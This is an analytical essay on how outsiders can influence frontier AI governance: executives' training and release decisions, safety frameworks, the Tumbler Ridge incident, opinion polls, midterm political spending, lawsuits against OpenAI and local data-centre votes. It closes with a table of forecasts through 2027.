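A developer's executives decide whether to start a large training run, and they rarely announce it beforehand. By the time outsiders hear about it, the company has usually committed the chips and the money, so stopping would waste much of both. Executives can still slow down, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to do with the most advanced models after several security breaches, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But a company that pauses alone may lose customers, and agreeing with rivals to pause may break competition law. Austin reports that developers call antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The White House accord appears to approve regular meetings between developers, but she thinks the administration could still use antitrust enforcement against a joint slowdown. Employees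 and rivals will probably influence decisions about training runs more than the public, which can act only indirectly, by electing lawmakers or opposing data centres.

Executives also decide whether to release a model, and a few outsiders are more closely involved at this stage. The company can still withhold the model, but it would lose the revenue it expected. Restricting access or adding a safeguard costs less, so outside testers are more likely to obtain these changes. They usually need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, which favours a few specialist organisations, while ordinary users can complain only after release.

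Companies write their own safety frameworks, within limits set by California's SB 53 and, for those that signed it, the EU's Code of Practice. Companies publish and revise these frameworks, which gives outsiders more time to influence them. Critics of a vague threshold can propose a better one for the next version, but they will struggle to add a kind of risk that the law and the Code leave out. Developers have tried public deliberation on how models should behave, but they would need to pose a much broader question for it to help add such risks.

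Outsiders have their best chance of influence over audit and reporting rules, provided that a legislature writes them. Legislators can still choose almost any rule before they introduce a bill. Nonprofits helped to write SB 53 at that stage, though they later failed to keep its audit requirement. Under the accord, however, the companies write their own minimum standards. The public seems to distrust that arrangement. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, reports that 43 per cent thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent mainly to protect the public.

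Outsiders can hardly take part in the immediate response to an incident, when a developer's staff may have only hours to act, but they can have much more influence in the following months. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account months earlier but hadn't told the police, because it judged that her activity didn't meet its threshold for doing so. CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the researcher Caio Machado, recounts that the company promised to change its reporting practice under pressure from the Canadian government. OpenAI has said it would report the same activity under its revised criteria.

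OpenAI has described how it would now treat the same facts, which is unusually good evidence that a rule changed. It is harder to tell who caused the change, because publicity and lawsuits pushed the company in the same direction as the government did. Machado also points out that the promise is voluntary and OpenAI could move the threshold again.

Incidents also draw more attention to some harms than to others. A shooting has identifiable victims and a date. Machado mentions people who are repeatedly denied benefits by automated systems and may struggle even to understand the decisions. No single event is likely to bring them the same attention.

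### What carries over from other fields

The health reviews' finding that communities mostly help with implementation probably doesn't apply to frontier AI. Health programmes need local people to hand out medicines, whereas a developer can release a model without help from the public. Outsiders may therefore be rare in both planning and implementation, apart from specialists who test models.

The evaluations of public services seem more relevant, since frontier AI resembles roads and other services where participation by individual citizens did little. The interviews with AI practitioners found that teams that met stakeholders often had no say over a system's purpose. This should also apply to frontier AI, and is even more likely when a training run is so expensive that only top executives can approve it.

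As Olson would expect, a handful of developers with billions at stake have organised, but his argument needs amending because their interests differ. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI, for example, have given money to opposing political groups. A few companies can therefore dominate a debate about regulation even though some of them lose.

Some features of frontier AI are also likely to concentrate influence more than in most other fields. Secrecy prevents outsiders from learning that a decision is pending. Fast decision-making helps people who already know the officials, as it did with the accord. Technical difficulty gives an advantage to organisations that can pay specialists.

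Public concern, specialist nonprofits and visible incidents counter AI companies' influence on officials. Officials who fear voters have a reason to look beyond the companies, and specialist nonprofits can give them technical advice that doesn't come from a developer, but there are few such nonprofits. Most likely, a few expert groups will gain influence alongside a few companies, while most of the public will still affect frontier AI only through elections, courts and local votes.

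### Divisions and money within civil society

If a few groups speak for everyone else, it matters which ones they are. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) compares how two very active organisations argued about the EU AI Act, to illustrate a split between traditional digital-rights groups, which put fundamental rights first, and newer, US-based groups focused on AI, which mainly want to reduce existential and systemic risks. Because civil society has little room to influence EU policy, Fenner expects one view of risk to prevail over the other.

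Two organisations are too few to show how many others fit either description. Still, the Code of Practice is consistent with Fenner's expectation, because its four compulsory risks are close to the newer groups' priorities and don't include large-scale discrimination. The newer groups may not be responsible for that omission, since Google and Microsoft also lobbied for it.

Groups concerned about discriminatory AI models and groups concerned about dangerous ones can cooperate on some issues. Incident reports and whistleblower protections can help expose both kinds of model. The sponsors of SB 53 included a group concerned with economic security as well as groups concerned with AI risks. Cooperation is harder when a rule lists only a few risks that must be addressed, or when officials will meet only one civil-society representative.

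NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures on political spending over AI, from the American midterm elections. Public First, which favours stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million. Its backers include Anthropic and Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

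Election spending shows how blurred the line between civil society and business has become. Public First uses money from Anthropic to campaign for rules that many nonprofits want and that would apply to Anthropic. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and also expect to cope with it better than its rivals. A legislator who hears from Anthropic, Public First and a nonprofit with the same donors may think three independent groups agree. Election spending doesn't show who funds the research and advocacy groups that answer consultations, however, so it can't show which side of Fenner's divide has more money.

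Neither AI-risk groups nor unions can claim to speak for the whole public. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll on the risks of AI's growth. The share of respondents who saw a high risk was 73 per cent for AI hacking secure systems, 65 per cent for many jobs disappearing, 54 per cent for greater economic inequality and 33 per cent for human extinction. AI-risk groups can cite the figure on hacking, and unions can cite the one on jobs. Only a large minority shares the view of the groups most concerned about extinction, though people can support precautions against a danger they consider unlikely.

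Digital-rights groups often act for people whom a majority might overlook, such as the families wrongly accused of fraud in the Netherlands, so low support in a poll wouldn't refute their claim to speak for those people. A better test is whether the people affected can correct the group, for example by voting for its leaders. A union can usually pass this test more easily than a research nonprofit that answers to donors, although the nonprofit may know more about AI models.

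The poll also suggests that groups concerned with security can seek votes from both parties more easily than groups concerned with inequality. Majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of hacking, but only 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 66 per cent of Democrats.

### Opinion polls

Polls reach people who will never answer a consultation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,202 American adults favoured requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were against. The interviews took place from 24 to 27 September, and the margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults polled in the same week thought AI was developing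 too fast in the United States. That poll used a probability-based panel and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

Support for some kind of safety rule is too high to be the result of sampling error, but more detailed results depend heavily on the question asked. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while only 33 per cent in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. Counting only the 38 per cent of Quinnipiac respondents who were "very" concerned removes most of the gap.

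Views of the political parties vary in the same way. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42 per cent of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better, 29 per cent preferred Republicans, and 13 per cent volunteered that there was no difference. In AP-NORC's poll of all adults, 23 per cent chose Democrats, 21 per cent chose Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither party. Much of the contrast may come from whether the pollster offered "neither" as an answer.

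AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) directly tested the effect of wording, using 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Given a choice between no local data centre and one with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent preferred no data centre. That share fell to 38 per cent when the data centre came with AI guardrails, a drop of 19 points and more than four times the survey's stated margin of error. The institute advocates for AI safety policy and chose the wording, but it published every question, which makes its choices easier to check.

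Developers also pay for polls. In July, three days before Massachusetts legislators were due to debate a bill with AI guardrails, GBH's *Most Mass Voters Support Proposed AI Regulations* (2026) reported that 75 per cent of the state's voters supported the bill in a poll sponsored by Anthropic. The result may be accurate, but Anthropic chose which bill to ask about and when. Like respondents to a consultation, people in a poll answer questions that somebody else has written, so a poll can strengthen an existing demand more easily than it can create a new one.

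### Elections

In the November midterms, voters elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, to the House of Representatives. Public First supported both, so its allies will be able to write federal bills themselves, which is a better position than commenting on someone else's draft.

Getting a federal bill passed is much harder. A spokesman for Leading the Future told NDTV Profit that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A bill also needs to avoid a presidential veto, so opponents have several chances to block it. British creators similarly found it easier to stop a change in copyright law than to get the disclosure rules they wanted.

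Campaign spending didn't reliably get donors the results they wanted. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Brockman then dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Overall, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 were in safe seats.

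The AI groups evidently noticed the public mood. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the groups were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, found that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections.

It is much less clear that AI decided who won. In a Quinnipiac University poll five weeks before the vote, Democrats led by 13 points on handling AI, but also by 13 on the cost of living and 24 on health care. A new member of Congress who campaigned on all three can reasonably claim that voters want AI regulation, but not that they chose a particular audit rule.

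### Lawsuits

Unlike a consultation, a lawsuit can compel a company to answer. CIVICUS Lens reports that British Columbia obtained the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat logs only by suing OpenAI, which had refused to share them. The province's claim is one of 38 against the company in an American federal court. Florida and eight other states have also sued OpenAI over alleged harm to young users and its claims about ChatGPT's safety.

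The plaintiffs allege that some OpenAI staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. Even if no court accepts this allegation, other developers can read it and decide to write down who makes such decisions. If the plaintiffs win large damages, every developer will have a financial reason to lower its reporting threshold, perhaps too far. Machado warns that a broad duty to report could lead companies to refer people who are writing fiction or describing a fear.

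The public can usually influence frontier AI through the courts only after somebody has suffered harm. A bereaved family can point to a conversation with an AI system and a death, but a group worried that a future model will escape human control has no comparable injury to show a judge. Such a group will probably achieve more by asking for rules on testing.

### Local votes on data centres

American voters have had their most direct say over AI through decisions about land and electricity. On 3 November, they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They passed five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other measures. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Residents themselves proposed more than half of the measures through citizen initiatives (Mother Jones, 2026,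 *Midterm rout for data centers*).

Few other forms of participation in AI give people as much power at the planning stage as a town's ability to refuse a data centre. But a refusal applies only to that town, and the developer can look elsewhere. If each town independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, a developer that approaches 20 towns still has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that accepts. The developer may have to pay more or wait longer, and widespread refusals could eventually slow the supply of computing power.

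The measures also have legal limits. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approved projects, and that several measures apply only to projects above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a set period, such as 180 days. It adds that new restrictions may benefit owners of existing sites by letting them charge higher rents.

People oppose data centres for different reasons. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, attributes local opposition in Ohio largely to electricity bills and worries about the grid. The AI Policy Institute's wording test suggests that some people also object to the lack of AI rules. A developer that pays for its own power plant might satisfy people worried about bills and the grid without changing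 how it tests its models. Local votes are therefore likely to affect where companies build and what they pay more than how safe their models are.

### Predictions to the end of 2027

The percentages below are judgements, not the output of a statistical model.

| Forecast | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer in the United States or the EU will need an outside body's approval to start a training run | 95% | A law or binding agreement that gives a regulator, auditor or public panel a veto |
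| Companies and officials will settle the accord's minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027, without an open call for comments | 85% | A published draft with a comment period, or a documented civil-society proposal that entered the standards before their first draft |
| At least one frontier developer will tighten a safety or reporting rule after an incident or lawsuit, while none credits a public consultation with a change of similar size | 75% | No such tightening, or a developer that makes such a change and credits a consultation |
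| At least one more American state will enact a frontier AI law containing a provision that a nonprofit proposed before the first draft | 70% | No such law, or a law from which legislators removed every such provision |
| New frontier rules will include more of what AI-risk groups ask for than of what digital-rights groups ask for | 65% | A rule that makes assessing large-scale discrimination as compulsory as assessing help with biological weapons |

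The second prediction will be tested soonest, but an apparent success would need careful interpretation. It is easy to confirm that there was no public call for comments, but that would not rule out private influence. For example, a nonprofit could persuade a company's lawyer by telephone without the public ever knowing.

Federal opposition makes the state prediction less certain. Nonprofits helped write California's frontier AI law, and only 16 per cent of the likely voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute wanted to bar states from regulating AI. But Trump has signed an order targeting state AI laws, and a governor may prefer to wait for Congress.

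The last prediction is the least certain because the midterms gave an advantage to politicians who talk about jobs, bills and inequality. If they write the next rules, they may want to hold developers responsible for harms that neither side of Fenner's divide prioritizes.
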